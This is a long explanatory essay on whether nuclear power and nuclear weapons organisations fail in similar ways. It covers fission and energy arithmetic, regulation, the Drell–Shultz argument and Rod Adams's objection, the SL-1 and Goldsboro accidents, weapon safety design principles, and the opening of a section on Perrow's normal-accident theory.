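# Shared failure modes of nuclear power and nuclear weapons organisations

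## The claim that nuclear power and nuclear weapons fail in similar ways

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons both release energy by fission, but different organisations run them, under different rules and for different purposes. Several writers on nuclear safety nonetheless hold that these organisations fail in similar ways, because both handle very dense energy, run complicated systems, rely on people who make mistakes and depend on governments that may be unstable. If they are right, an accident at a reactor is evidence about the safety of an arsenal, and vice versa.

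### Fission, reactors and weapons

Fission starts when a neutron, an uncharged particle, enters a heavy nucleus such as that of uranium-235, the uncommon form of uranium that splits most readily. The nucleus deforms and breaks into two fragments, usually of unequal size, releasing two or three new neutrons and about 200 million electronvolts of energy. That is about fifty million times the energy a carbon atom releases when it burns, according to the explainer site The Primer Desk.

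The new neutrons can split further nuclei, producing a chain reaction. Its course depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. One fission leads to *k* fissions in the next generation and *kⁿ* in the *n*th. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* equals 1, it continues at a steady rate, a state called criticality. If *k* is above 1, it grows, and with *k* at 2 the eightieth generation alone would contain about 10²⁴ fissions. In a weapon, a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty would take less than a microsecond.

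The operators of a power reactor hold *k* at 1, mainly by moving materials that absorb neutrons into or out of the core. The heat makes steam, which drives a generator. After the chain reaction stops, the fragments keep heating the fuel because they are radioactive. This decay heat melted the cores of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, after a tsunami had cut off the power for cooling.

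A weapon needs *k* to be well above 1, but only for an instant. Chemical high explosive squeezes a piece of plutonium until it undergoes a runaway chain reaction. In a modern thermonuclear weapon, this first stage then ignites a second, which releases energy by fusing light nuclei.

### Who runs, guards and regulates them

In the United States, electricity companies run most power reactors and pay for the guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, licenses and inspects the plants, and the industry funds a large part of its budget. The operators also check on each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and its worldwide counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, sits above the national regulators but has a modest budget. Around 2012 it was €333 million, a tenth of which went to safety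 and security.

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories design the nuclear parts of American weapons, and Sandia National Laboratories is responsible for most of the several thousand other components. The Air Force and the Navy hold and guard the finished weapons and would deliver them. The Departments of Energy and Defense set the safety standards for weapons that they themselves build and deploy, and no separate agency licenses warheads as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

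The Atomic Energy Commission once oversaw both nuclear weapons and nuclear power in the United States. It had to build up the arsenal and promote civil nuclear power, while also protecting the public from the fallout of weapons tests and the dangers of nuclear power. The United States broke up the commission in 1974 and gave the regulation of power plants to a new agency. Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* describes the reasons as mainly political and a matter of public confidence. India and, after Fukushima, Japan have since taken first steps in the same direction.

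### Where the argument comes from

Commentators linked Fukushima to nuclear weapons within weeks of the accident. Joe Cirincione and Paul Carroll of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear weapons, wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and the Japanese accident had in common a collective deception that "we can always control the nuclear machines we invented" (*Hiroshima to Fukushima*). That August the mayor of Nagasaki, Tomihisa Taue, recalled that many people had believed the myth that power plants were safe, and asked whether they still believed that nuclear deterrence made the world safer (Kawasaki 2015, *As Fukushima proved, nuclear dangers persist*).

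These were appeals more than arguments. A fuller treatment came out of a conference at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, on 3 and 4 October 2011. The Hoover Institution said the purpose was to explore the similarities and differences between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, as part of the reassessment after Fukushima. The two leading figures, former US secretary of state George Shultz and Sidney Drell, a theoretical physicist who had long advised the US government on national security, edited the papers into a book, *The Nuclear Enterprise* (2012). It has parts on weapons safety, reactor safety, economics and regulation, and the media. The title refers to all the organisations that build, run and oversee either technology as a single enterprise, which proved contentious.

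*The Interplay Between Civilian and Military Nuclear Risk Assessment, and Sobering Lessons*, by the physicist Christopher Stubbs (2012), is the chapter that addresses the comparison most directly. It compares civil and military methods and draws on the Japanese accident and the Space Shuttle. Drell's own chapter in *The Nuclear Enterprise* gives the numerical limits that American warheads must meet and refers the reader to Stubbs on how much confidence those numbers deserve.

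Drell and Shultz then joined Steven Andreasen, a former arms control director on the White House National Security Council staff, to put the case to a wider audience. A short version, "A Safer Nuclear Enterprise", appeared in the journal *Science* on 8 June 2012. A longer essay from the Hoover Institution has nearly the same text as the book's introduction, and lays down three principles:

- Calculations of nuclear risk are fallible in both sectors. Serious accidents are rare, so there is little data, and a single variable that exceeds expectations can overwhelm the safety systems.
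- The risks will probably grow as reactors and weapons spread to unstable regions.
- No country is immune. The United States alone had 32 "Broken Arrows" between 1950 and 1980, the military's term for serious accidents with nuclear weapons that create no danger of nuclear war.

Four recommendations accompany the claim. Every level of both sectors should treat safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against theft, sabotage and attack) as overriding priorities. Independent regulators should enforce this. Independent experts should review all work on both weapons and reactors. Governments should aim to rely less on nuclear weapons, keep them out of dangerous hands and eventually remove them as a threat. This last recommendation concerns only weapons and does not follow from the comparison, since someone could agree that weapons organisations fail much as power companies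 do and still want to keep the weapons.

The participants generally felt that the American enterprise met very high standards, and they worried most about countries new to the technology. They wanted the two sectors to hold a regular dialogue in which each would study the other's accidents and close calls.

### The four features

Different people separately made the points about dense energy, complexity, fallible operators and political volatility, so listing them together makes the case for shared failure modes look more settled than it is.

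*Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) comes closest to covering the whole list. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied industrial disasters, wrote that Fukushima showed the risk of letting high concentrations of energy, economic power and political power form, and that there will always be operator errors. But he was writing about industrial disasters in general, and he thought Fukushima was almost commonplace except for its size.

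Perrow also focused on complexity. He argued that some systems will sooner or later produce what he called a normal accident, because their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and their processes follow each other too closely for anyone to step in. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear weapons in his book *The Limits of Safety*. *Soviet and Russian false alarm* (2026), a post on the Russian record, finds "a good argument" that nuclear weapons operations are prone to such accidents, but adds that little information exists about Soviet and Russian operations.

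*Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (Dumas, 2001) gives the fullest statement of the claim for human error alone. Lloyd Dumas, an economist, cites a US government study in which human error contributed to 73% of the most serious American military aircraft accidents of 1994 and 1995. He also cites a Union of Concerned Scientists study of ten American nuclear power plants, which traced nearly 80% of reported problems to worker mistakes or badly designed procedures. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the first is about aircraft rather than nuclear weapons, and the second combines workers' mistakes with managers' bad procedures, which need different remedies.

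Political volatility is the loosest of the four parallels. Drell, Shultz and Andreasen refer to regions where conflict is likely and new nuclear states may lack the institutions to cope. *New nuclear capacity won't fix today's energy problems* (2026), an expert comment from the University of Oxford, describes a milder case. After Fukushima, the German government suspended its earlier extensions of reactor lifetimes and then phased out nuclear power, with broad support in parliament. Some German politicians have since called that decision a mistake. Such reversals can wreck a power company's plans, but the relevant question here is whether they make a reactor more dangerous.

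### The argument, step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons organisations both handle energy so dense that one failure can cause a catastrophe.
2. Both run systems so complex that some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw.
3. Both rely on people, whose rate of error training can lower but never bring to zero.
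4. Both depend on governments for rules, protection and often money, and a government can change or collapse faster than anyone can make the nuclear material safe.
5. The way an organisation fails depends mostly on features like these, and only a little on what the organisation is for.
6. Therefore nuclear power and nuclear weapons organisations fail in similar ways.

Premises 1 to 4 are at least plausible for both sectors, though each needs checking against real accidents. The argument depends most on premise 5, which is the least defended and is easy to doubt. A power company that shuts down a suspect reactor loses money, while a missile force that stands down temporarily cannot do what it exists to do. A weapon that doesn't work when properly ordered also counts as a failure, and power stations have no exact equivalent. An organisation's purpose might therefore have a large effect on how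 it fails.

Something like premise 5 nevertheless underlies a lot of writing on weapons safety. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws on catastrophic accidents with other hazardous technologies to argue that nobody can eliminate the risk of a nuclear detonation. The causes it names are competing agendas within organisations, biases, human frailty and system failures that designers and operators cannot comprehend. None of these is unique to power companies or armies. Outsiders also have a practical reason to argue this way, because nuclear-armed states disclose little about their safety records and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

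A different worry is that the argument is too general. A large chemical plant is also complex, has fallible staff and depends on a government. If premises 2 to 5 are right, dangerous industries in general fail in similar ways, and the nuclear pair is just one case among many. Perrow would probably have accepted this. He thought the pair was special because of the scale of the harm, and in an earlier article he wrote that nothing people build, except nuclear bombs, "has as much catastrophic potential as nuclear power plants" (Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*). That point concerns premise 1. Dense energy explains why a failure matters so much, but does rather little to explain how it happens.

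### Three claims of different strength

People who say that the two sectors "fail in similar ways" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons both pose a hazard of radioactive contamination, but their hazards differ in almost every other way. *From Fukushima to Disarmament*, a 2011 Project Syndicate commentary, makes the boldest claim of similarity. It says that the nuclear reactions in reactors and weapons are the same, and so are the radioactive products that wind and water carry away. This is correct, but radioactivity is only part of a weapon's effect, and the rate of release makes an enormous difference. Cirincione and Carroll acknowledge that the bombing of Hiroshima was deliberate and almost instantaneous, with 135,000 people killed or injured, while the effects of Fukushima spread over days, weeks or years. Drell, Shultz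 and Andreasen likewise judge a reactor accident to be far less devastating than a nuclear detonation, and probably more likely.

The case is better for shared organisational weaknesses. Drell, Shultz and Andreasen point out that safety competes with other goals in both sectors. More safety can mean less available and less reliable weapons for war fighters, and more regulation and higher costs for utilities. Drell's chapter describes how weapon designers during the Cold War gave priority to explosive power for a given weight and to missile range, while "safety was, in general, not viewed with quite the same urgency". The Hoover essay's civil example is Japan, where the supposedly independent watchdog advising the government was working with the utilities to turn public opinion in favour of nuclear power.

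Secrecy may be another shared failure. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that governments often play down accidents with nuclear weapons or withhold the details, partly for fear of exposing weaknesses, and that this hinders accountability and learning. The Project Syndicate commentary accuses Fukushima's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, of a long history of falsifying and covering up its safety data. The governments and the company had different reasons for hiding information, but both kept it from people who might have learned from it.

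Still, these are examples, mostly chosen by people who already thought the comparison was sound. Nobody in this group counted failures of each type in both power and weapons organisations. Counting them would also be hard because so much of the public record on weapons accidents is American.

The claim that **the same remedies** would work in both sectors is the most useful if true, but it does not follow from the claim that they share weaknesses, because a remedy that suits one sector may not suit the other. Cirincione and Carroll wanted the safety review of American power plants to cover military nuclear sites too. The second and third recommendations of Drell, Shultz and Andreasen are for independent regulation and peer review in both sectors. In Britain, Policy Exchange's *The Nuclear State* proposes a formal framework to align the civil and defence sides.

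Risk calculation, a remedy used in nuclear power, seems to carry over well enough to a nuclear weapon as a machine, but much less well to governments' decisions about using it. The technique estimates the chance of a catastrophe from the sequences of events that could lead to it. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight have embraced it, but says that applying it to the failure of nuclear deterrence meets significant difficulties. Drell's chapter describes weapons engineers using it on the electrical system of a warhead.

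### Rod Adams's objection

Not everyone in the nuclear industry welcomed being grouped with nuclear weapons as a single enterprise. In November 2013 Shultz, Drell, the former senator Sam Nunn and the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, spoke at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society. Rod Adams, a former naval officer who writes in favour of nuclear power, attended and came away disappointed. He replied on his site, Atomic Insights, with *Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons are not inherently linked as a single enterprise* (2013).

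Adams objects mainly to the cost. As he heard them, the speakers were so worried about bomb material reaching the wrong hands that no level of security would satisfy them, so its cost would have no limit. Power companies in competitive markets will therefore choose other kinds of plant that don't carry this open-ended cost. He also thought the worry was misplaced, because used fuel from an ordinary reactor did not need such uncompromising protection and a nation determined to have a bomb could make one from natural materials anyway.

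He asked the speakers, "How secure is secure enough?" He said that one well-run plant was about to close, partly because of its operating costs, and that about half its staff were there to protect low-enriched uranium. Shultz answered that the consequences of a lapse were so horrific that safety and security had to come first, without compromise. He then praised the power industry for policing itself, since every operator knows that an accident at one plant affects them all. Moniz talked about moving used fuel to central storage sites.

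Neither man said how much would be enough, and Adams has a point about this. The Hoover essay ends with "no reasonable effort should be spared" but doesn't define "reasonable", which is the point in dispute. Adams's figure for staff comes from a single plant and his own question, but the worry does not depend on the exact share.

Adams objects to a link through proliferation, the spread of weapons by way of civil technology. His objection does not address the claim about how organisations fail. Others defend that link. Ramana (2026), in *The Innate and Inseparable Ties Between Nuclear Weapons and Energy*, cites a retired Canadian general who wanted his country to keep its options open on nuclear weapons, and who counted its civil infrastructure and scientists among its assets. Johnstone and Stirling (2021) make an industrial case, and quote an estimate that the skilled people of the civil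 industry are worth $26.2 billion to the American defence nuclear sector. All of this could be wrong and the two sectors might still fail alike, because organisations can fail in similar ways without being linked. Dumas, for example, discusses hospital errors, a Concorde crash and the sinking of a Russian submarine on the same page as nuclear power plants.

Adams's objection does bear on the claim about remedies, at least for security. A rule that makes sense for guarding a warhead may be a waste of money for guarding low-enriched fuel, even though guards get bored in both places. His objection does not apply to lessons that weapons organisations take from the power industry. If the weapons laboratories copied the self-policing that Shultz admired in the power industry, the power companies would not bear the cost.

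## How much energy each technology holds and how it is kept in check

The argument's first premise, that both kinds of organisation handle very dense energy, is the easiest to check because it requires only arithmetic. Reactor operators and weapon designers control that energy in nearly opposite ways.

### A kilogram of uranium and a kilogram of TNT

The 200 million electronvolts from one fission are 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 1,000 ÷ 235 × 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, or about 2.56 × 10²⁴. If every one of them splits, the energy comes to

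2.56 × 10²⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ J ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³ J.

Nave, in *Nuclear Blast Damage*, puts the energy of a ton of TNT at 4.1 × 10⁹ joules, or 4.1 × 10⁶ joules per kilogram. The uranium therefore holds 20 million times as much energy as the same mass of TNT. Fully splitting one kilogram of it releases as much energy as 20 kilotons of TNT, the yield Nave quotes for the Hiroshima bomb.

A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, a third of which becomes electricity. In a day it splits a little over three kilograms of fuel and releases 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules, the energy of about 62 kilotons of TNT. This does no damage because the release is spread over 24 hours and water carries the heat away as fast as the fuel produces it. The fuel's energy density matters for safety because even a small fault can have large effects. A milligram of uranium-235 holds the energy of 20 kilograms of TNT,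 so a fault involving a speck of fuel can wreck a room if the energy comes out quickly.

A power reactor holds at least a year's fuel in its core from the day it starts, so its operators can't cut off the fuel supply and must instead control the rate of the reaction. In a coal-fired station, the crew can stop the conveyor, which leaves the fire with only a few minutes' fuel.

### Delayed neutrons

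If all the neutrons in a water-cooled reactor were released at the moment of fission, no motor could push a control rod in fast enough to control the power. The neutrons from one fission take roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next. If *k*, the number of new fissions that each fission causes, rose from 1 to 1.001, the power would grow by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, in one second (10,000 generations).

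Reactors are controllable because a few of the neutrons come late. Over 99% are "prompt" neutrons, which emerge at the instant of fission. The remaining 0.65% or so come from the radioactive fragments, after a delay that ranges from a fraction of a second to more than a minute and averages about 13 seconds. This raises the average across all neutrons to about 0.08 seconds (0.0065 × 13), hundreds of times the figure for prompt neutrons alone. With these delayed neutrons and *k* at 1.001, the power takes most of a minute to double, which leaves time for instruments, motors and people to respond.

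This holds only while the reactor needs its delayed neutrons to sustain the reaction. If *k* rises past about 1.0065, roughly two-thirds of one per cent above the steady-state value of 1, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves and the delayed neutrons no longer determine how fast power rises. The reactor is then "prompt critical", and people can no longer control it. With *k* one percentage point above that threshold, power nearly triples every hundredth of a second.

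### The SL-1 accident

Three military operators died on 3 January 1961 when their reactor crossed that threshold. The Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One, or SL-1, stood at a government testing station in Idaho. It was a prototype for remote military bases and had five control rods. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962) gives its size as three megawatts of heat, enough for 200 kilowatts of electricity and some space heating. Combustion Engineering, a private contractor, ran it for the Atomic Energy Commission.

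The night crew had come in to finish maintenance after the Christmas break. According to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators concluded that one of the men lifted the central rod by hand to reconnect it to its drive, and that the rod had a history of sticking. At 9:01 p.m. the reactor went prompt critical. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* puts the peak power at nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the rated power, in a pulse of about four milliseconds.

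In the SL-1 accident, a power surge of 20,000 megawatts lasting four milliseconds released 80 megajoules, roughly the energy of 20 kilograms of TNT, from the fission of about one milligram of uranium. The heat flashed water into steam, which drove the water above it into the lid of the partly filled vessel. What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* gives the pressure of this "water hammer" as 10,000 pounds per square inch, almost 700 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel jumped to the ceiling and dropped back, shearing its pipes. The building was a steel-plate shell with ordinary doors and was not designed to withstand pressure, yet Tardiff reports that it kept in most of the radioactive particles.

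Why the rod came out so far remains unknown. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) records that the inquiry could not decide whether the man pulled it deliberately or it stuck and then came free as he pulled. The inquiry board did not blame the crew. It found that the contractor had kept running a reactor in substandard condition, and that the commission had never made clear who was responsible for continuing safety inspections. One fault was that strips in the core containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, had deteriorated, which left the reactor more reactive than its designers had planned.

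For a designer the motive hardly matters, because one person should not have been able to do this by lifting one rod. Robert Wilson, a member of the commission, told Congress that in future designs moving a single rod would not be enough to make a reactor go critical. The commission surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the country and tightened some of the licences. One supervisor recalled that some reactors in Idaho stayed shut for two years while committees expanded two-page procedures into thick books.

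### Why a power reactor cannot explode like a bomb

The SL-1 accident was about as violent as a runaway in a small reactor gets, yet it split only a milligram of the kilograms of uranium in the core. A nuclear explosion requires the chain reaction to run through most of its generations before the material moves apart. In a weapon the generations are short enough because the neutrons are fast and explosives have compressed the nearly pure fissile metal.

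The fuel of an ordinary power reactor is only 3–5% uranium-235, and an accident cannot enrich it. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which seldom splits and tends to absorb fast neutrons. The reaction continues only because water slows the neutrons to speeds at which uranium-235 easily absorbs them. This slowing takes time, so each generation of the chain reaction lasts thousands of times longer than in a weapon. If the power rises out of control, the hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons, the water boils and stops slowing them, and eventually the core bursts, since an accident cannot hold the fuel together. All of this happens while only a minute share of the fuel has split.

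Even without a nuclear explosion, steam can blow a reactor apart, as it did in 1986 at Chernobyl, where the reactor's design meant that losing water increased the reaction. Ordinary explosions can break open a reactor building, which is dangerous because of the radioactive material inside.

### Decay heat

Even when the control rods go in on time and the chain reaction stops, the decay heat remains. A standard approximation for it is

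P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²],

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts after a year at full power:

- One second after shutdown the fraction is 6.4%, or about 190 megawatts.
- After an hour it is 1.1%, or 32 megawatts. More detailed tables come out nearer 40.
- After a day it is 0.47%, or 14 megawatts.

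The decay heat falls steeply at first and then very slowly. Fourteen megawatts would still boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour. Over the first day, the shut-down core releases 1.7 × 10¹² joules, the energy of about 400 tons of TNT. The operators cannot switch this heat off. They can only keep water moving past the fuel, or at least keep the fuel under water, and they must do so for weeks.

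Even when the reactor is running, a small lapse in cooling can destroy fuel. Tardiff describes an accident at a Westinghouse test reactor near Pittsburgh on 3 April 1960. For an experiment, the operators had cut the flow of cooling water from 15,000 to about 5,250 gallons a minute. The power then fell by more than half in two minutes, for no reason they could see, and they withdrew control rods to bring it back. One fuel element had already melted, and the added power made things worse, though nobody received an excessive dose of radiation. The probable cause was a flaw over half an inch wide in the bond between the fuel and its metal covering, which stopped heat from leaving the fuel. A later check of about 100 unused elements from the same batch found dozens of defects.

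### Always and never

A nuclear bomb in storage produces almost no heat and needs no attention to stay as it is, but it must be ready to release its energy all at once. It must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise, a requirement American weapon engineers call "always/never".

Safety and reliability can conflict, because any switch that blocks an accidental signal may also fail and block a genuine one. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that Sandia's engineers wanted to fit missile warheads in the late 1950s with devices that would close a circuit only when they sensed the conditions of a real flight. The Army objected that an additional switch would make the warheads less reliable. The engineers may also have been tactless in calling the devices "goofproofers", as Air Force officers told them that they had no "goof off" personnel.

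In early bombs, the nuclear material was kept apart from the explosive until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, the laboratories built "sealed-pit" weapons, with the material sealed inside. These needed less maintenance and were quicker to use, which suited bombers on constant alert, but they lacked the protection that separation had provided. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", but a Sandia study the following year described safety in a force kept at high readiness as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

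One protection is that the explosive around the plutonium must detonate at several points at once and press inwards evenly to set it off properly. In a fire or crash, the explosive is more likely to detonate at one point and compress the plutonium unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield, which the American standard defines as anything above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

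The limit of four pounds (1.81 kilograms) of TNT is equivalent to 7.4 × 10⁶ joules. Each fission releases 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so reaching the limit takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ fissions, in less than a tenth of a milligram of plutonium. A chain reaction that doubles with every generation reaches that number in about 57 generations, while an explosion that can destroy a city takes about eighty. The limit is strict compared with the pulse at the SL-1 reactor, which released ten times as much energy.

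One-point safety does not prevent two dangers. The explosive can still scatter the plutonium, as it did near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, after a B-52 collided with its tanker. The explosive in two of the four bombs went off when they hit the ground, and the United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. The weapon's firing system could also receive the right signal by accident and set off all the points together, as designed.

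### The Goldsboro accident

This second danger nearly became real three weeks after the deaths at SL-1. On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to the official summary, reprinted in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), two bombs left the aircraft as it broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage, and the other fell free and broke apart. Each had a yield of four megatons, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that gets American government records declassified. A 3,000-megawatt reactor takes two months to produce as much energy as one of these bombs could release.

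The bomb with the parachute came closer to exploding. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how the break-up of the aircraft pulled out pins that normally come out only when a crew means to drop the bomb. The bomb's power supply started and the arming sequence continued until a single switch, which the crew had left at "safe", stopped it. The other bomb's sequence stalled earlier because its parachute never opened, but the impact turned its switch to "armed". By luck, the impact also broke the electrical contacts inside.

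Officials judged these events very differently. The first field report, which the National Security Archive has also published, found that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. In 1969 Parker Jones, a weapon safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones knew of several other flights on which this kind of switch had been in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reported on his memo when it became public.

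Both judgements can be right. The last barrier worked as its designers intended. The others gave way because a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose, so they gave no protection when it was needed. One-point safety would not have helped either. *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013), a post on the historian's blog Restricted Data, calls that reassurance irrelevant to Goldsboro and adds that some American designs were not one-point safe anyway.

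### Keeping energy out

After more crashes, including one at Thule in Greenland in January 1968, Sandia set up a department for weapon safety. Its engineers burned and crushed components. Weaver writes that they found circuit boards could melt and connect to the wrong places, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and a blow could force a switch shut. Earlier designers had assumed that heat would break a circuit. The department concluded that nobody could list every possible accident, let alone test for it, and looked for a design that would stay safe in accidents nobody had thought of.

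The approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety rests on three principles. The first is isolation, in which a strong barrier encloses the parts that can set off the explosive and keeps electricity and other energy away from them.

The barrier still needs a gate, because a weapon that nothing can reach will never work. The gate is a "strong link", a switch that blocks ordinary current and opens the way only when it receives one elaborate pattern of signals. This follows the principle of incompatibility, which requires the energy or information that arms the weapon to be unlike anything an accident produces. The pattern exists nowhere in the weapon until the crew sends it, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Donnell explains that after Goldsboro the designers wanted an unambiguous sign of human intent, which acceleration or air pressure could not supply.

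No barrier survives every fire, so the third principle, inoperability, requires an essential part of the weapon to fail early and permanently. Designers call this part a "weak link". It may depend on a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier fails. In a fuel fire both heat up together, and the weapon is safe provided the weak link fails before the barrier. Any stray current that later gets past the barrier then cannot set off the weapon.

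All this depends on engineers knowing how their materials behave, and Weaver admits that this knowledge is limited. Most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe, until accidents and tests showed otherwise.

### Peurifoy and the older weapons

By about 1972 Sandia knew how to build a safer weapon, but thousands of older weapons were still in service, many on alert. Robert Peurifoy, who became the laboratory's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and decided the country had been lucky. He required the new safety features in every new design. He also pushed to refit or retire the old weapons, which was much harder.

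Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints a letter that Glenn Fowler signed to the Atomic Energy Commission in November 1974. Fowler wrote that most aircraft-delivered weapons dated from a time when planners expected them to stay in storage bunkers. Since the early 1960s, however, crews had kept them on ground and air alert, next to fuel and running engines. He said that all the aircraft-delivered weapons then in use fell short of the newer standards for accidents. He recommended refitting or retiring seven types and replacing several more over the next decade.

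According to the National Security Archive, William Stevens, a manager of weapon safety at Sandia who took part in these events and later wrote a history of them, described the response as "mostly delaying actions". Sandia began showing visitors a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, which infuriated some defence officials, who saw it as an attack on their management of the stockpile. During a formal review in the mid-1970s, reviewers could not even calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. Senior officials reasoned that because no accidental nuclear detonation had happened so far, more studies and gradual replacement would be enough. That was poor reasoning, because a few dozen accidents without a detonation are weak evidence that the chance is as low as one in a million. But refitting a weapon took money and pulled it out of service, and the military also had to consider the "always"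 half of the requirement.

New weapons got the enhanced features first, and Sandia National Laboratories dates the first bomb that had them to 1977. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted in principle recommendations for the most urgent older types, yet as late as 1990 only half the stockpile had the features. By then the argument had narrowed to the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, and the *Washington Post* took up the story the next year. By the end of 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime. A tribute to Peurifoy from Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) lists twelve years of effort, more than 5,000 people briefed, two scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé.

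The SL-1 accident and the bomb accident, which happened within three weeks of each other in 1961, showed that a reactor's safety could depend on one rod and a bomb's on one switch. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor and shared responsibility for the bomb, could keep test reactors shut for two years while disrupting little beyond the experimenters' work. Grounding the alert bombers would have meant giving up part of the deterrent. This is some evidence against the premise that an organisation's purpose has little to do with how it fails, because the two sectors had made much the same technical mistake and their purposes affected how long they lived with it.

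### Energy kept out, heat taken away

In *Comparison of methodologies for assessing the risks from nuclear weapons*, written at Sandia, Benjamin says that a principal concern with a weapon is to stop electrical energy from reaching the nuclear parts during a crash or fire. The foremost concern with a reactor is to keep coolant around the core when other systems fail. A reactor that has been running is safe only while something keeps removing its heat, whereas a weapon is safe as long as energy is kept out.

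Electricity is the threat to a weapon, whereas a reactor is in danger when it loses power, as Fukushima showed. A weapon designer can arrange for fire to destroy a vital part and leave the bomb harmless, but a fire that destroys a reactor's pumps or cables brings the core closer to melting. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, distinguishes passive safety features, which are already in their safe state, from active ones such as an air bag, which must act to provide protection. Weapon designers rely on passive features wherever they can. Most operating power reactors need working pumps, valves and a power supply to keep the core cool after shutdown, although newer designs can cool themselves for days by gravity and natural circulation.

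This contrast is between each sector's main concern, and both sides have exceptions. The SL-1 reactor failed because of its chain reaction, not its cooling, and the harm at Palomares came from plutonium without a nuclear detonation. Still, the contrast limits how much of the argument can rest on dense energy. Both sectors handle it, but an engineer who moved from one to the other would have to unlearn some instincts.

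### What each can release

A steam or hydrogen explosion at a reactor can wreck the building and kill people nearby, but it cannot flatten a city as a nuclear weapon can. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977) puts the energy of the first fission bombs in the thousands of tons of TNT and that of thermonuclear weapons in the millions. One of the Goldsboro bombs would have released 200 million times the energy of the SL-1 pulse if it had exploded. When a weapon explodes in the air, about half of its energy goes into blast and about a third into a flash of heat. For a four-megaton weapon, that flash carries over 5 × 10¹⁵ joules, mostly within seconds. This is some 3,000 times the decay heat that the reactor in the earlier example gives off in its first day after shutdown.

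For radioactivity, the order eventually reverses. The decay heat formula also works for the fragments from a bomb, and decay heat roughly indicates how strongly they radiate. The table compares an explosion that releases one megaton of energy from fission with the core of the 3,000-megawatt reactor after a year at full power.

| Time after explosion or shutdown | Fragments from one megaton of fission | Reactor core |
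|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,900 MW | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 64 MW | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 6 MW | 8 MW |
| 1 year | 0.05 MW | 0.8 MW |

The bomb's fragments are far more dangerous than the reactor core's for the first few days. After about a week the core's are more dangerous, because the short-lived fragments in both have mostly decayed and the core, in its year of running, has split as many nuclei as 23 megatons of fission. The core holds about 40 kilograms of caesium-137, while the explosion produces under two kilograms. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and is the main reason people cannot return to contaminated land. The bomb scatters all of its caesium, but the reactor's has to escape from the fuel, the vessel and the building to do any harm outside, and much of it may never get out even in a bad accident.

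## Complex, tightly linked systems and the accidents they produce

A reactor or a weapon can release its energy by accident only if its safeguards fail. In his theory of normal accidents, Charles Perrow argued that the safeguards in some technologies are bound to fail, however good the staff and equipment are. He counted nuclear power and nuclear weapons among these technologies.

### Perrow's two dimensions

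Perrow came to this view through the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania. He wrote a paper for the President's Commission that investigated it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he gave four features of a normal accident. The warnings make sense only afterwards, several pieces of equipment or design fail, the operators make mistakes that can be recognised only once the logic of the accident is clear, and the failures together do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

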